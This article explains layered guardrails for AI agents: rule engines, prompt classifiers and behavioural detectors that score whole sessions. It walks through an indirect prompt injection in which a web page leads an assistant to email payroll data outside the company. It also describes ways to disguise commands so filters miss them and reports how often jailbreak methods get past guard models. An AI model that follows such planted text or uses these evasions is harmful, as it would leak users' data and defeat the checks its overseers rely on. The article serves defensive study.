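# Layered guardrails for AI agents: combining prompt filters with models of behaviour over a session

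## AI agents, the attacks on them and the places where a check can sit

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over several steps, for example to read files, send email, search the web or run code. A guardrail is a check outside the agent's model that can allow, restrict or block the agent's inputs, outputs or actions. Layered guardrails put several such checks around one agent. Some use hand-written rules or a trained classifier to judge a single item, such as one message or one proposed action. Others, called trajectory detectors, score the whole session so far. A session is one continuous run of exchanges between a user, an agent and its tools. Developers combine the two kinds of check because an attacker can put an entire attack into one message or spread it over steps that each look harmless.

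Guardrails for language models began as filters for chatbots. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that a model without memory takes one input and gives one output, so filters on both ends cover it. Early work on attacks also assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, instead planted instructions in material that a model would retrieve, and showed the attack working against Bing's GPT-4 chat. Once models could call tools, the order of events mattered as well, since an email that is harmless before the agent opens a confidential file can be a leak afterwards. Guard models have adapted slowly, and Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, still describe them as tools mainly for content moderation.

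### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's work into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason about a plan. The model then generates a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its parameters. The software around the model, usually called the host, executes the call. The result comes back as new text in the model's context, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer.

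The model itself executes nothing. Between the proposed call and its execution there is a gap, and outside code can intervene there.

The loop also matters for security because it puts everything in one context, with only textual separators between the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to this lack of separation, because untrusted text can imitate trusted text. Chu describes the same fault as an inverted hierarchy, in which most agents treat web pages and tool results as if they carried authority, although these should rank below the developer, the operator and the user.

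### Direct, indirect and multi-step attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user writes it, and indirect if it arrives in a web page, a file or a tool result. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the risk list of the non-profit security foundation OWASP, notes that the text need not be visible to a person, as long as the model can parse it. Greshake and colleagues found that invisible text on an open web page steered the browser sidebar assistant reading it.

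In August 2026, OWASP's practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Ranked by recorded incidents alone, it would not have made the top ten. OWASP says few clean exploits reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent injection. This is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it. OWASP advises assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's own resistance, and limiting what the model can then do.

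A multi-step attack spreads the harmful objective over a session. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes requests and actions that are each plausible on their own, with the intent apparent only over the full trajectory, the ordered record of inputs, tool calls and results. Chu attributes the harm to the combination of authorised actions. In *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, Yu and Guo (2026) list multi-turn escalation as a third type of attack, alongside direct and indirect injection, but add that a skilled attacker can combine any of the three with a sequence of turns whose individual prompts look like ordinary traffic. Who supplied the text and how many steps the attack takes are better treated as separate questions, because an indirect injection, for example, can do its damage in one step or in ten.

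### The office assistant and the payroll file

Take an office assistant that works for a payroll clerk. In one session it does four things:

1. It fetches a web page about new payroll tax rates.
2. It summarises the page.
3. It reads the company's payroll file.
4. It emails a comparison of old and new deductions, with names and salaries, to an address outside the company.

The attacker may have written the web page, which near the end advises readers to compare the new rates with their current payroll and send the comparison to a help desk for review. The page contains no command to ignore earlier instructions and no odd formatting, so a human reader would take the advice for clumsy customer service. Alternatively, the attacker may have gained access to the clerk's account and typed four ordinary requests.

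Each of these steps can be routine on its own. Staff fetch and summarise pages all day, the clerk opens the payroll file every month, and many companies send salary data to an outside accountant. The instructions for judging single actions in *StepGuard* (2026), a method for training guardrails that check each step, state that sensitive tools are not automatically unsafe. The problem is how the steps connect, because the salaries went to an address taken from a page that nobody at the company had vetted. Jiao and Anderson distinguish more generally between harmful content, which is directly visible, and unsafe tool use, which depends on whether an action fits the interaction that produced it.

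Yu and Guo simulate nearly the same sequence, in which the agent makes harmless fetches, reads sensitive data and then sends data outside. They call it "context laundering", one of their four attack families.

### Where a check can sit

A check can intervene at five places. They differ in what information is to hand.

| Place | Information available | In the payroll session |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The user's message, and often the user's identity and role | A request to summarise a page on tax rates |
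| Tool result | The returned text and the tool it came from | The page, with its advice to send a comparison |
| Proposed action | The tool's name and parameters, before execution | An email call with an outside address and a body |
| Final output | The answer on its way to the user | A correct summary of the tax changes |
| Stored session state | Earlier calls and results, sensitivity labels, approvals, memory entries | A web fetch, then a payroll read, then an address that first appeared on the page |

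Commercial platforms support checks at most of these points. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists user input, tool calls, tool responses and output. The two tool checks are in preview and available only for agents. Tool calls and responses can go unscanned without anyone noticing, because an agent's own guardrail fully replaces the one on its underlying model. This happens if the agent's guardrail has controls only for input and output.

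The proposed action is the last point where a check can prevent the harm. A host can hold back a bad answer before anyone reads it, but, as *Reassembling Distributed Risk* observes, an executed action may be difficult to reverse. In the payroll session, a check on the final output runs after the email has been sent, and the summary it examines is good. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. In OpenAI's kit, where several agents can work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer. Developers can run an input check before the agent starts or, to save time, in parallel with it, in which case the agent may already be working when the result arrives.

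Stored state gives a check the session history that the other four places lack. Microsoft's announcement of the Agent Control Specification, an open format for runtime policies on agents, gives the example of a Slack credential that is fine for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control can decide whether a credential may call a resource, but not whether the call is still safe after everything the agent has touched. The announcement adds that content classifiers often receive only isolated text, without data labels or information about the tool that is about to run.

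A check at the right place doesn't automatically get the session's history either. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines eight interception points, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown, but the software that evaluates the policies keeps no record of its own. According to the documentation, the host submits a complete snapshot at each point, so earlier tool calls count only if the host has included them. In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent proposes a message, and the policy receives only the tool's name and the recipient. It denies any recipient outside the company. That rule would stop the payroll leak, but it would also block every legitimate email to a customer. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) gives a guardrail much more information at the same point: the user's task, the interaction history, the current action plan and the list of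 available tools.

Long-term memory persists between sessions, so an agent can store a planted instruction today and act on it weeks later in an unrelated session. Chu notes that no single session then contains evidence of both events. A check on memory has to run when the agent writes an entry or reads it back. The security site NHIMG reports that OWASP's Agent Control Standard has hooks at both points. This standard is separate from Microsoft's scheme, which has the same initials.

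### Scoring one item and scoring the session

Yu and Guo treat a session as a numbered series of turns. Each turn $t$ is a pair: the input $x_t$ that enters the model's context, and the action $a_t$ that the agent takes. The prefix $S_{1:t}$ holds the pairs from the first turn up to turn $t$. A prompt-level defence takes a single item $e_t$, which may be a message, a tool result or a proposed action, and computes

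$$s_t = h(e_t).$$

A trajectory detector computes

$$r_t = f(g(S_{1:t})),$$

where $g$ turns the prefix into features, for instance the number of turns since the agent last read a sensitive file, and $f$ turns the features into a risk score. What separates the two is the input to the function. Either can be a rule, a small classifier or a large language model, and either can run just before a tool call.

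Only the trajectory detector can work when a session is harmful and yet

$$h(e_t) < \tau \quad \text{for every item } e_t,$$

with $\tau$ the threshold at which the prompt-level defence blocks. Suppose a classifier gives the four payroll steps scores of 0.10, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.45, and blocks at 0.50. Nothing fires. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches the email, but it also catches every harmless email that reads the same way, because $h$ returns the same score for the same item whatever came before it.

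Adding up the item scores is a crude form of trajectory scoring. The sum for this attack is 0.95, but ten harmless page fetches at 0.10 each add up to 1.00, so the sum ranks the harmless session as more suspicious. A useful detector therefore has to consider how the steps relate to one another. Even then, the condition makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the same four steps had sent the same file to the company's real accountant, and nothing in the record showed that the company knew the address, no function of the prefix could tell the two sessions apart.

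Wang and colleagues divide the literature in a similar way. Of the 41 defence papers they reviewed, 18 describe defences that work on the text going into or out of the model and keep no state. Another 16 describe defences that work on execution and keep state, though many of these control which data may influence which action and never compute a score for the session. The defences in the remaining seven retrain the model or read its internal signals.

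### The measures

The miss rate is the share of attacks that a layer lets through. If 100 attacks reach a filter and 20 pass, the miss rate is 20 per cent. Many papers instead report recall, which is 100 per cent minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a layer flags, so 10 flags on 1,000 harmless items make 1 per cent. Over a session, a check with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate that runs on each of 20 steps will interrupt about 18 per cent of harmless sessions, if its errors are independent.

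Both rates depend on the threshold, the score at which a layer acts. Yu and Guo use two thresholds. If the score is below the first, the host allows the action. If it is between the two, the host restricts the action, for example by disabling privileged tools or asking for confirmation. If it is at or above the second, the host blocks the action.

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless session, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect ranking. Suppose four attacks score 0.95, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, and five harmless sessions score 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The attack scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.90, the detector misses three of the four attacks and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, it misses no attacks and flags one of the five harmless sessions. AUROC does not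 depend on the threshold, so a high value alone is not enough to predict how many attacks a running system will miss or how many false alarms it will raise.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal with the defences running. It can be much lower than the miss rate. If a guardrail misses 80 of 200 injections but the agent follows only 30 of those, the miss rate is 40 per cent and the attack success rate is 15 per cent.

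Yu and Guo's simulation shows how much these numbers can differ. They built synthetic sessions in which the signs of an attack are spread across turns, then tested a classifier that reads only the current turn. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 and almost never raised a false alarm, but at its working threshold it missed 85 per cent of the attack cases and stopped only 15 per cent of the attack sessions. A simple keyword filter ranked cases far worse, with an AUROC of 0.63, and missed 75 per cent of the attack cases, yet it stopped 68 per cent of the attack sessions. Much of the gap arises because each case is a prefix of a session. Every prefix of a session that ends badly counts as an attack, including the opening fetch, when nothing has yet gone wrong. A defence can therefore miss most of those prefixes and still stop the session with one alarm before the email goes out.

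## Rule filters and prompt classifiers

Hand-written rule filters and trained prompt classifiers both check one item at a time. A rule misses any attack its author did not think of, while a classifier misses attacks unlike those it was trained on and flags harmless text that resembles them.

### Patterns in text and conditions on tool calls

The simplest rule matches a pattern in text. Developers usually write the pattern as a regular expression, a compact notation that can describe the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" with any spacing, or any string shaped like a phone number. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), cites a personal-data detector that finds phone numbers and email addresses this way. The paper evaluates guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it has learned to refuse.

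Rule filters match patterns of characters, but a language model can understand an instruction even when the expected characters are missing. An attacker can put invisible characters between the letters, swap letters for look-alikes or encode the whole instruction in Base64, which writes data as a run of letters and digits. In the prompt-injection survey by Wang and colleagues, four of the 37 attack papers describe attacks that hide instructions in encodings or file layouts. Filters therefore normalise text before matching it. They convert it to one case, strip invisible characters, map look-alike letters to ordinary ones and decode any encoding they recognise. Someone has to anticipate each disguise, and none of these steps helps against a plain paraphrase such as "the guidance you got earlier no longer applies".

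Rules on a proposed action are more reliable than rules on prompt text, because the host receives the tool's name and its arguments as separate fields. The rule in Microsoft's example denies any email recipient outside the company. It applies however the attacker persuaded the agent to send the email, because the recipient field holds the same address. This advantage shrinks when an argument is itself free text, such as a shell command, a database query or the body of an email, because the rule must again match patterns in the text.

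### The AgentTrust rule engine

AgentTrust is an open-source guardrail that sits between an agent and its tools. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes it in enough detail to follow a single command through it. The agent's host submits each proposed action as a record with a type (file read, shell command, network request and so on), the tool's name, its parameters, a description and the raw text of the command. The engine then does four things:

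1. A normaliser rewrites shell commands in nine ways to expose what they hide. The command `r=rm; $r -rf /`, for example, stores the name of the delete command in a variable, and the normaliser puts the name back. It only edits text and never runs any part of the command, since running it could cause the damage that the check is there to prevent.
2. An analyser searches the original and every rewritten variant for 42 risk patterns concerning files, shell commands, networks and credentials.
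3. A policy engine compares the action with 170 rules. Each rule has an identifier, the action types it applies to, a regular expression, a risk level and a verdict.
4. The most severe match among all rules and variants decides the outcome, so an extra rewriting step can reveal a danger but cannot hide one.

| Verdict | What happens to the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It runs | No rule or pattern matches |
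| Warn | It runs, and the operator sees a caution | A command that asks for administrator rights |
| Review | It waits for a person or a second policy | The engine has crashed while checking it |
| Block | It does not run | A forced deletion of a folder and everything in it |

A warning does not stop an action, so Yang rightly counts a dangerous action that gets only a warning as a miss. A crash leads to review, but an action that matches no rule goes through unless the operator changes the default.

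Yang wrote and labelled 300 test actions, of which 133 should pass, 38 deserve a warning and 129 should be blocked. The rules gave the right verdict on 95.0 per cent. They missed seven of the dangerous actions (5.4 per cent) and flagged three of the harmless ones (2.3 per cent). A plain list of 50 forbidden patterns flagged no harmless actions but missed 88.4 per cent of the dangerous ones. With the optional session tracker switched off, the rules took about 0.2 milliseconds to check an action on a laptop. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model that Yang prompted to judge the same actions, took 1.3 seconds.

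Rules are worth keeping because they are fast and people can audit them. AgentTrust's report on an action lists the identifiers of the rules that fired, so an engineer who finds a false alarm can see which rule to change. Rules also give the same verdict on the same action every time, which a language model accessed through a commercial API may not.

The 95 per cent needs a caveat, because Yang used these 300 actions to develop the rules. In the version history, an early release with 22 rules scored 44.3 per cent on them, and adding 46 rules raised that to 94.0 per cent. A later release with 86 rules reached 97.7 per cent. After Yang roughly doubled the number to 170, the score was 97.0 per cent, as there was almost nothing left in the set for new rules to catch. Without four extra rules for made-up domain names in the test, that last score is the 95.0 per cent above.

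A second set of 630 actions covers more tools and more disguised commands, with 188 harmless actions, 98 that deserve a warning and 344 dangerous ones. Yang reports 96.7 per cent accuracy on it in one place and 95.4 per cent in another, and later attributed the difference to those four extra rules and to whether the session was reset between actions. When an action in this set exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the action in the set, so neither figure measures accuracy on unseen cases.

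The set is still useful for comparing the engine's parts. Switching the normaliser off raised the miss rate from 6.4 to 15.7 per cent, or from 22 to 54 of the 344 dangerous actions. On the first set, which contains few disguised commands, switching it off changed nothing. The normaliser also has gaps. In one failure that Yang reports, a command to delete the entire disk, encoded and then wrapped in another command, got only a warning and would have run.

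### Actions nobody wrote rules for

A month later, in a second paper also called *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tried the same 170 rules on 189 new actions. A second person, not an author of the paper, relabelled the actions without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. The rules missed 52.9 per cent of the dangerous actions and flagged 22.4 per cent of the harmless ones, which is consistent with 46 misses among 87 and 13 false alarms among 58. Both rates were higher than on familiar actions, where the patterns had almost never matched anything harmless, presumably because Yang had seen the harmless cases too and could write patterns that avoided them.

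Yang explains this by dividing dangerous actions into two kinds. Lexical ones contain a fixed string that harmless actions hardly ever contain, such as a command that opens a remote shell to an outside machine. Semantic ones look like harmless actions but differ in their destination, content or purpose. For example, the same upload command can send usage statistics to the team's monitoring service or stolen credentials to an attacker. If the credentials go to a folder that the attacker controls on an approved storage service, a rule that checks the destination allows the theft.

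Different actions can also have the same harmful effect, much as different sentences can have the same meaning. In Yang's example, an attacker who wants to copy a whole database table can use the database's export command, a variant of it, a function on the server or a loop that reads a page of rows at a time. A rule against the export command does not stop the other three methods.

To test whether more rules would close the gap, Yang wrote an extra rule pack for cloud services, container management and build pipelines, using separate development examples. It raised accuracy on the 189 actions from 48 to 56 per cent and cut the miss rate from 52.9 to 33.3 per cent, with no change in false alarms. Accuracy on cloud credentials rose from 40 to 70 per cent. Accuracy did not change on databases (29 per cent), package installation (50 per cent) or a category of monitoring tasks that look suspicious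 but are often harmless (59 per cent).

Yang's conclusion that no number of rules can cover the semantic categories is stronger than the figures support. The paper labels five of its eight categories semantic, and accuracy rose in two of them, from 52 to 65 per cent for network traffic and from 36 to 48 per cent for build pipelines. The new rules were written for cloud services and build pipelines, so it is not very surprising that accuracy on databases did not change. A rule pack written for databases would have been a fairer test.

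The logical part of the argument is sound but narrower. Yang gives the example of a command that reads a stored password, which an engineer may run to repair a failing service and a thief may run to steal the password. If the two commands are identical, no filter that reads only the text can separate them, whether it is a regular expression or a trained classifier. Most of the 189 actions cannot be like this, though, because Claude Opus 4.8, prompted as a judge, gave the right verdict on 86 per cent of the database actions, against 29 per cent for the rules. Some of the information it used may have come from extra context, since the judge's prompt in the first version of AgentTrust includes a plain-language description of the action. A model that understands a single action can therefore detect much of what rules miss in it.

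### How a classifier turns text into a verdict

A prompt classifier learns from texts that people or other models have labelled as attacks or as harmless. The network turns a text $x$ into a vector of numbers $\phi(x)$, and a final layer turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \phi(x) + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\,y \log s(x) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1 - s(x)\bigr),$$

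where $y$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. The loss is large when the model is confidently wrong. Nothing in this procedure defines what an attack is, so the classifier picks up whatever separates the two piles of examples. If commands appear only in the attack pile, it will learn that commands are suspicious. The harmless examples therefore matter as much as the attacks, and for an agent they ought to include the instructions, configuration files and help pages that it reads on a normal day.

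Some guard models are language models that write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probability that the model gives to the word "unsafe" can also serve as a score, which is then compared with a threshold. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for running guardrails on encrypted prompts, expresses three quite different guardrails in this form.

Developers have to set the threshold from data. One way is to run the classifier on harmless traffic from the intended application and choose the threshold that gives a tolerable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 harmless texts and a limit of 1 per cent, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. Developers then measure the miss rate on a separate sample of attacks. That sample has to be large enough for a reliable estimate, because a classifier that misses none of 100 attacks could still have a true miss rate as high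 as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tool results, of which 100 contain an injection, and the classifier has a 10 per cent miss rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. It catches 90 injections and flags 999 harmless results, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. A classifier can therefore do very well on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, yet produce mostly false alarms in use.

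Wang, Ji and colleagues' test of a perplexity filter shows what a badly placed threshold does. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens, the word pieces that a model reads, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

Some automated attacks append gibberish that happens to break a model's defences. Gibberish has high perplexity, so a filter can block prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Wang, Ji and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among a standard benchmark's harmful requests, which are written in ordinary language. The filter let through every prompt from eight of nine attack methods, and 62 of 100 prompts from the ninth, which does use gibberish. A lower threshold would have caught more of the gibberish, but fluent attacks don't have unusually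 high perplexity, so no sensible threshold would catch them.

Attackers can also search for text that gets past the threshold. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 37 attack papers automate this search, while defences and benchmarks still rely mainly on hand-written templates for testing. A miss rate measured on templates therefore probably understates how often a filter will miss attacks from someone who can keep trying.

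### Long inputs, user text and tool results

A small classifier reads a limited number of tokens at once, and a web page or log file can be much longer. If the rest is cut off, an attacker can hide an injection there. Developers usually divide the text into overlapping windows, score each one and take the highest score. Without the overlap, a window boundary might cut an injection in half. But false alarms add up over windows, as they do over the steps of a session. If the false alarm rate is 1 per cent per window and the errors are independent, a harmless page of ten windows triggers an alarm 9.6 per cent of the time. The developer should therefore set the threshold on whole documents of realistic length, because a threshold that suits single windows will be too low for them.

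User messages and tool results need separate treatment. "Send the comparison to this address" is normal in a user message but deserves a closer look when it appears in a web page. A classifier that receives only the text cannot distinguish the two cases, so the host has to supply the source or use a different model or threshold for each.

A guardrail that treats every instruction in a tool result as an attack will block some legitimate work. Wang and colleagues point out that agents often have permission to act on what they read, for example when a user asks one to follow the steps in a configuration file. They call these context-dependent tasks and find that most benchmarks leave them out. A defence that ignores or rejects everything in a tool result can therefore score well on these benchmarks but be useless for real work. It is hard for a classifier to tell legitimate instructions from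 attacks because a file the user wants followed and a file an attacker planted may contain the same sentence.

### Injection detectors and content classifiers

The term "guard model" covers two kinds of classifier. An injection detector, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, looks for text meant to take control of a model. The version that Wang, Ji and colleagues tested has only 86 million parameters and looks for both jailbreaks and injections. A content classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, looks for harmful subject matter like violence or weapons. The version in the same evaluation is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, and it assigns unsafe text to a category of harm.

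An injection can be free of harmful content. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" belongs to no category of harm, so a content classifier would be correct to label it safe. Conversely, a user may ask how to build a weapon without trying to manipulate the model, and an injection detector would be correct not to flag the request. Yang adds that a content classifier's verdict on a destructive command depends on the surrounding words, even though the important fact is that the command cannot be undone. That seems right, but Yang did not measure it. Yang planned to test Llama Guard 3 but could not reach the service that hosts it.

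Meta has since released newer versions of both models, and Alibaba's Qwen team has its own family of content classifiers, Qwen3Guard. The figures below are for the older Meta models, so they are a better guide to how the two types differ than to how well a current product would perform.

### The 2025 evaluation of jailbreak guardrails

Wang, Ji and colleagues tested nine guardrails, some of them in two versions, against nine ways of attacking a chat model. These results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the model's answer the highest of five scores for harmfulness. The table compares the miss rates of Prompt Guard and Llama Guard when each checks the user's input.

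| Attack | Prompts | Prompt Guard misses | Llama Guard misses | Success with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 1,000 | 0% | 56.3% | 7.8% |
| GCG: gibberish suffix found by search | 100 | 8% | 39% | 13% |
| AutoDAN: readable prompts bred by a genetic algorithm | 100 | 42% | 48% | 2% |
| TAP: prompts refined by a second model | 100 | 94% | 46% | 13% |
| LLM-Fuzzer: altered human templates | 100 | 0% | 68% | 49% |
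| DrAttack: a request split into innocent parts | 100 | 94% | 84% | 10% |
| MultiJail: requests in Bengali | 315 | 100% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| ActorAttack: a prepared conversation | 600 | 99.5% | 96.7% | 22.7% |
| X-Teaming: a conversation that adapts to the replies | 100 | 100% | 100% | 91% |

Prompt Guard caught all 1,000 prompts from the internet and every altered template, but only six of the 100 prompts that a second model had refined. This is probably because it recognises the tricks used in familiar jailbreaks, and a refined prompt may contain none. Llama Guard caught more of the refined prompts, perhaps because they still mention a harmful topic. Prompt Guard's perfect score on the internet prompts may also overstate how well it works, because those prompts were public and its training data may have included them or similar ones.

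Prompt Guard missed an average of 59.7 per cent across the nine attacks, and Llama Guard missed 70.4 per cent. The attack success rate fell from 23.7 per cent without a guardrail to 16.3 per cent with Prompt Guard and 22.7 per cent with Llama Guard. Llama Guard's drop is small partly because the chat model already refused most of these requests, and blocking an attack that would have failed anyway does not lower the success rate. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it decides, did best on this measure, reducing attack success to 13.5 per cent when it checked the input. It was also among the slowest and most memory-intensive guardrails.

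The paper also ranks the guardrails by an overall score, and Prompt Guard comes first. This ranking is a misleading guide to security because the score is a plain average of five measures, two of which are delay and memory use. Prompt Guard adds very little delay and uses very little memory, so its score is high despite the attacks it misses.

Three of the guardrails, Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, also ran against attacks spread over several messages, in a version that checks the model's answer together with the dialogue so far. Without a guardrail, about 136 of the 600 prepared conversations succeeded, or 22.7 per cent. Llama Guard lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent, a difference of about two attacks, WildGuard to 14.8 per cent and GuardReasoner to 10.7 per cent. Against the conversations that adapt, attack success was between 95 and 96 per cent with these guardrails and 91 per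 cent without. With 100 attempts each, the difference may be chance, but there is no sign of any protection.

Access to the conversation history was evidently not enough. These guardrails classify the text of a conversation as harmful or harmless, and may not have been trained to recognise how a harmless opening leads to a harmful request. The result doesn't show that trajectory detectors for agents also fail, because the test involved no tools and so produced no record of which files an agent opened or where it sent their contents. Trajectory detectors rely mainly on such records.

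### Harmless requests that get flagged

Wang, Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on two sets of harmless prompts: 805 ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and 1,000 prompts drawn at random from OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 requests that only sound dangerous. The highest rate on the ordinary instructions was 8.3 per cent, for GradientCuff, which inspects the model's internal gradients. The highest on OR-Bench was 22.1 per cent, for a version of SelfDefend, which has a second language model examine the request. Prompt Guard and Llama Guard raised far fewer false alarms on OR-Bench. Because OR-Bench consists of difficult cases, its rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but a security team or a hospital might see such requests every day.

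Yang's first paper has a more recent measurement, which covers agents' actions rather than chat. Yang used NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for adding checks to language models, to ask DeepSeek-V3 whether each action was safe. This setup flagged 96.2 per cent of the 133 harmless actions in the first test set and 98.4 per cent of the 188 in the second, including routine commands for checking the state of a code project. Yang attributes this to the toolkit being designed for chatbots, where a needless refusal does little harm, and not to poor tuning. But the same model, given a short safety prompt without the toolkit, flagged only 7.5 and 3.2 per cent of the same actions. How the model is asked clearly makes a large difference, and a better prompt inside the toolkit might have fixed much of the problem.

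Even with a good prompt, false alarm rates can vary with the model and the actions tested. In the second paper, Yang gave several models the same prompt and the same 188 harmless actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 1.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 flagged 19.7 per cent. On the 133 harmless actions of the first set, both flagged 3.0 per cent, so comparing false alarms on that set alone would not have revealed the difference.

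### The payroll session under both layers

In the office assistant's session, both layers get several chances to catch the attack. The user's request to summarise a page on tax rates is harmless, and any sensible classifier will classify it that way. An injection detector has its best opportunity with the page itself, which contains the attacker's text, but that text is only polite advice, similar to a sentence on thousands of legitimate help pages. A threshold low enough to catch this page would also flag many of those. A content classifier has even less to detect, because nothing about tax rates is harmful. If the attacker types the requests from the clerk's account, there may be no suspicious text anywhere.

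The payroll read gives neither layer much information. A rule can flag the file as sensitive, but the clerk opens it every month. Whether this read is proper depends on who is asking and why, and the file path shows neither. AgentTrust's action record has no dedicated field for the user's role or for an approval. A host could add one, and a rule could then block anyone outside the payroll department from the file. The rule would still let the clerk's agent in, because the agent has the clerk's permission, even though that permission is for payroll work and the agent is now doing something else.

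AgentTrust's rules would probably let the email pass, since a message with a table of salaries falls outside the areas that Yang lists, and AgentTrust allows any action that matches no rule. A rule written for this company could send any email to review if the recipient is outside the company and the body contains more than a few salary figures. It could exempt the accountant's address to avoid delaying the monthly message. This rule would stop the leak in both versions of the attack without using any information about the web page.

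However, somebody has to think of the rule first, and it covers only one way of leaking the data. The agent could write the deductions into a shared document and email the link, so the message would contain no figures. It could also describe the data in prose, such as "Anna's pay goes down by about forty euros", which a pattern for salary tables would not match. A classifier might interpret that sentence correctly but would have no basis for flagging it, because colleagues in a payroll office write such sentences to each other all the time. The email is a leak because the address came from the web page that the agent fetched at the start of the session, and the email does not contain that information.

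## Detecting attacks from behavioural features of a session

A program can trace the email's address by comparing the email with earlier steps of the session. It can also count how many sensitive files the agent has opened in the last few turns, or check whether the company has written to an address before. A behavioural detector is a classifier trained on such facts after they are converted into numbers. Yu and Guo's 2026 framework does this with methods that banks use to stop fraudulent payments. They propose it as a supplement to prompt filters and rules.

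### From card payments to tool calls

A bank can rarely tell from a single card payment whether the cardholder made it. Forty euros at a petrol station is ordinary, so a fraud system compares the payment with what came before it. Four kinds of comparison carry over to agents:

| Signal | Card payments | Agent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Six payments in ten minutes | Several high-risk tool calls within a few turns |
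| Novelty | A first purchase from an unknown device | A first email to an unknown address |
| Escalation | A one-euro test payment, then a large one | A public page, then a confidential file, then a transfer outside |
| Mismatch | A delivery address far from the billing address | A payroll read during a task about public tax rates |

The timing is also similar, since a bank must decide before the money leaves and a guardrail before the tool runs. But banks have years of history on each customer, and customers report payments they did not make, which gives the bank labelled examples. Nobody has an equivalent supply of labelled agent sessions. Yu and Guo found no suitable public collection, partly because such records contain private data, so they simulated their own sessions.

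Their detector has the form $r_t = f(g(S_{1:t}))$. The function $g$ turns the session so far into 42 numbers: 11 about prompts, 8 about the session, 6 about tools, 6 about the context in which the agent runs, and 11 that Yu and Guo call fraud-inspired, which track behaviour across turns. Many features cover only a recent window, for example the number of high-risk tool calls in the last $k$ turns and the rate of denied or escalated requests.

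For $f$ they use XGBoost, a widely used program that builds a classifier out of many small decision trees. With $z_t = g(S_{1:t})$, the usual two-class version computes

$$r_t = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-b - \sum_{m=1}^{180} T_m(z_t)\bigr)}.$$

Each of the 180 trees $T_m$ applies up to four yes-or-no tests to the features and returns a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree reduces the error left by the earlier ones. Because a tree can combine several tests, it can return a high number for a payroll read followed by an email to a new address, and a low number for either event alone.

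### Features of the payroll session

A few simplified features, in the style of the framework but not taken from it, show what the classifier has to work with. For velocity, let $h_i$ be 1 if turn $i$ contains a high-risk call, here the payroll read or the outside email, and count the last three turns:

$$V_t = \sum_{i=\max(1,\,t-2)}^{t} h_i.$$

For escalation, give each turn a sensitivity level $\ell_t$ of 1 for a public page or its summary, 3 for a confidential file and 4 for sending data outside, and subtract the average of the earlier levels. At the email this gives

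$$E_4 = 4 - \frac{1 + 1 + 3}{3} = 2.33.$$

Mismatch is the share of steps so far that the user's request did not call for. After the email, it is two out of four. Novelty is 1 if the account has never written to the recipient. The last feature is 1 if the recipient's exact address appears in text from an untrusted source. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), another detector that uses XGBoost, has a similar feature among its 17. That feature compares the values in a proposed call with the raw text of earlier untrusted results, so it does not rely on the agent to report where a value came from.

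The table gives these features for the attack through the web page. The last two columns show the final turn of two other sessions with the same four steps. In one, an attacker types the requests from the clerk's account. In the other, the clerk asks for all four steps and the email goes to the company's accountant.

| Feature | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 4, attacker in the account | Turn 4, email to accountant |
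|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
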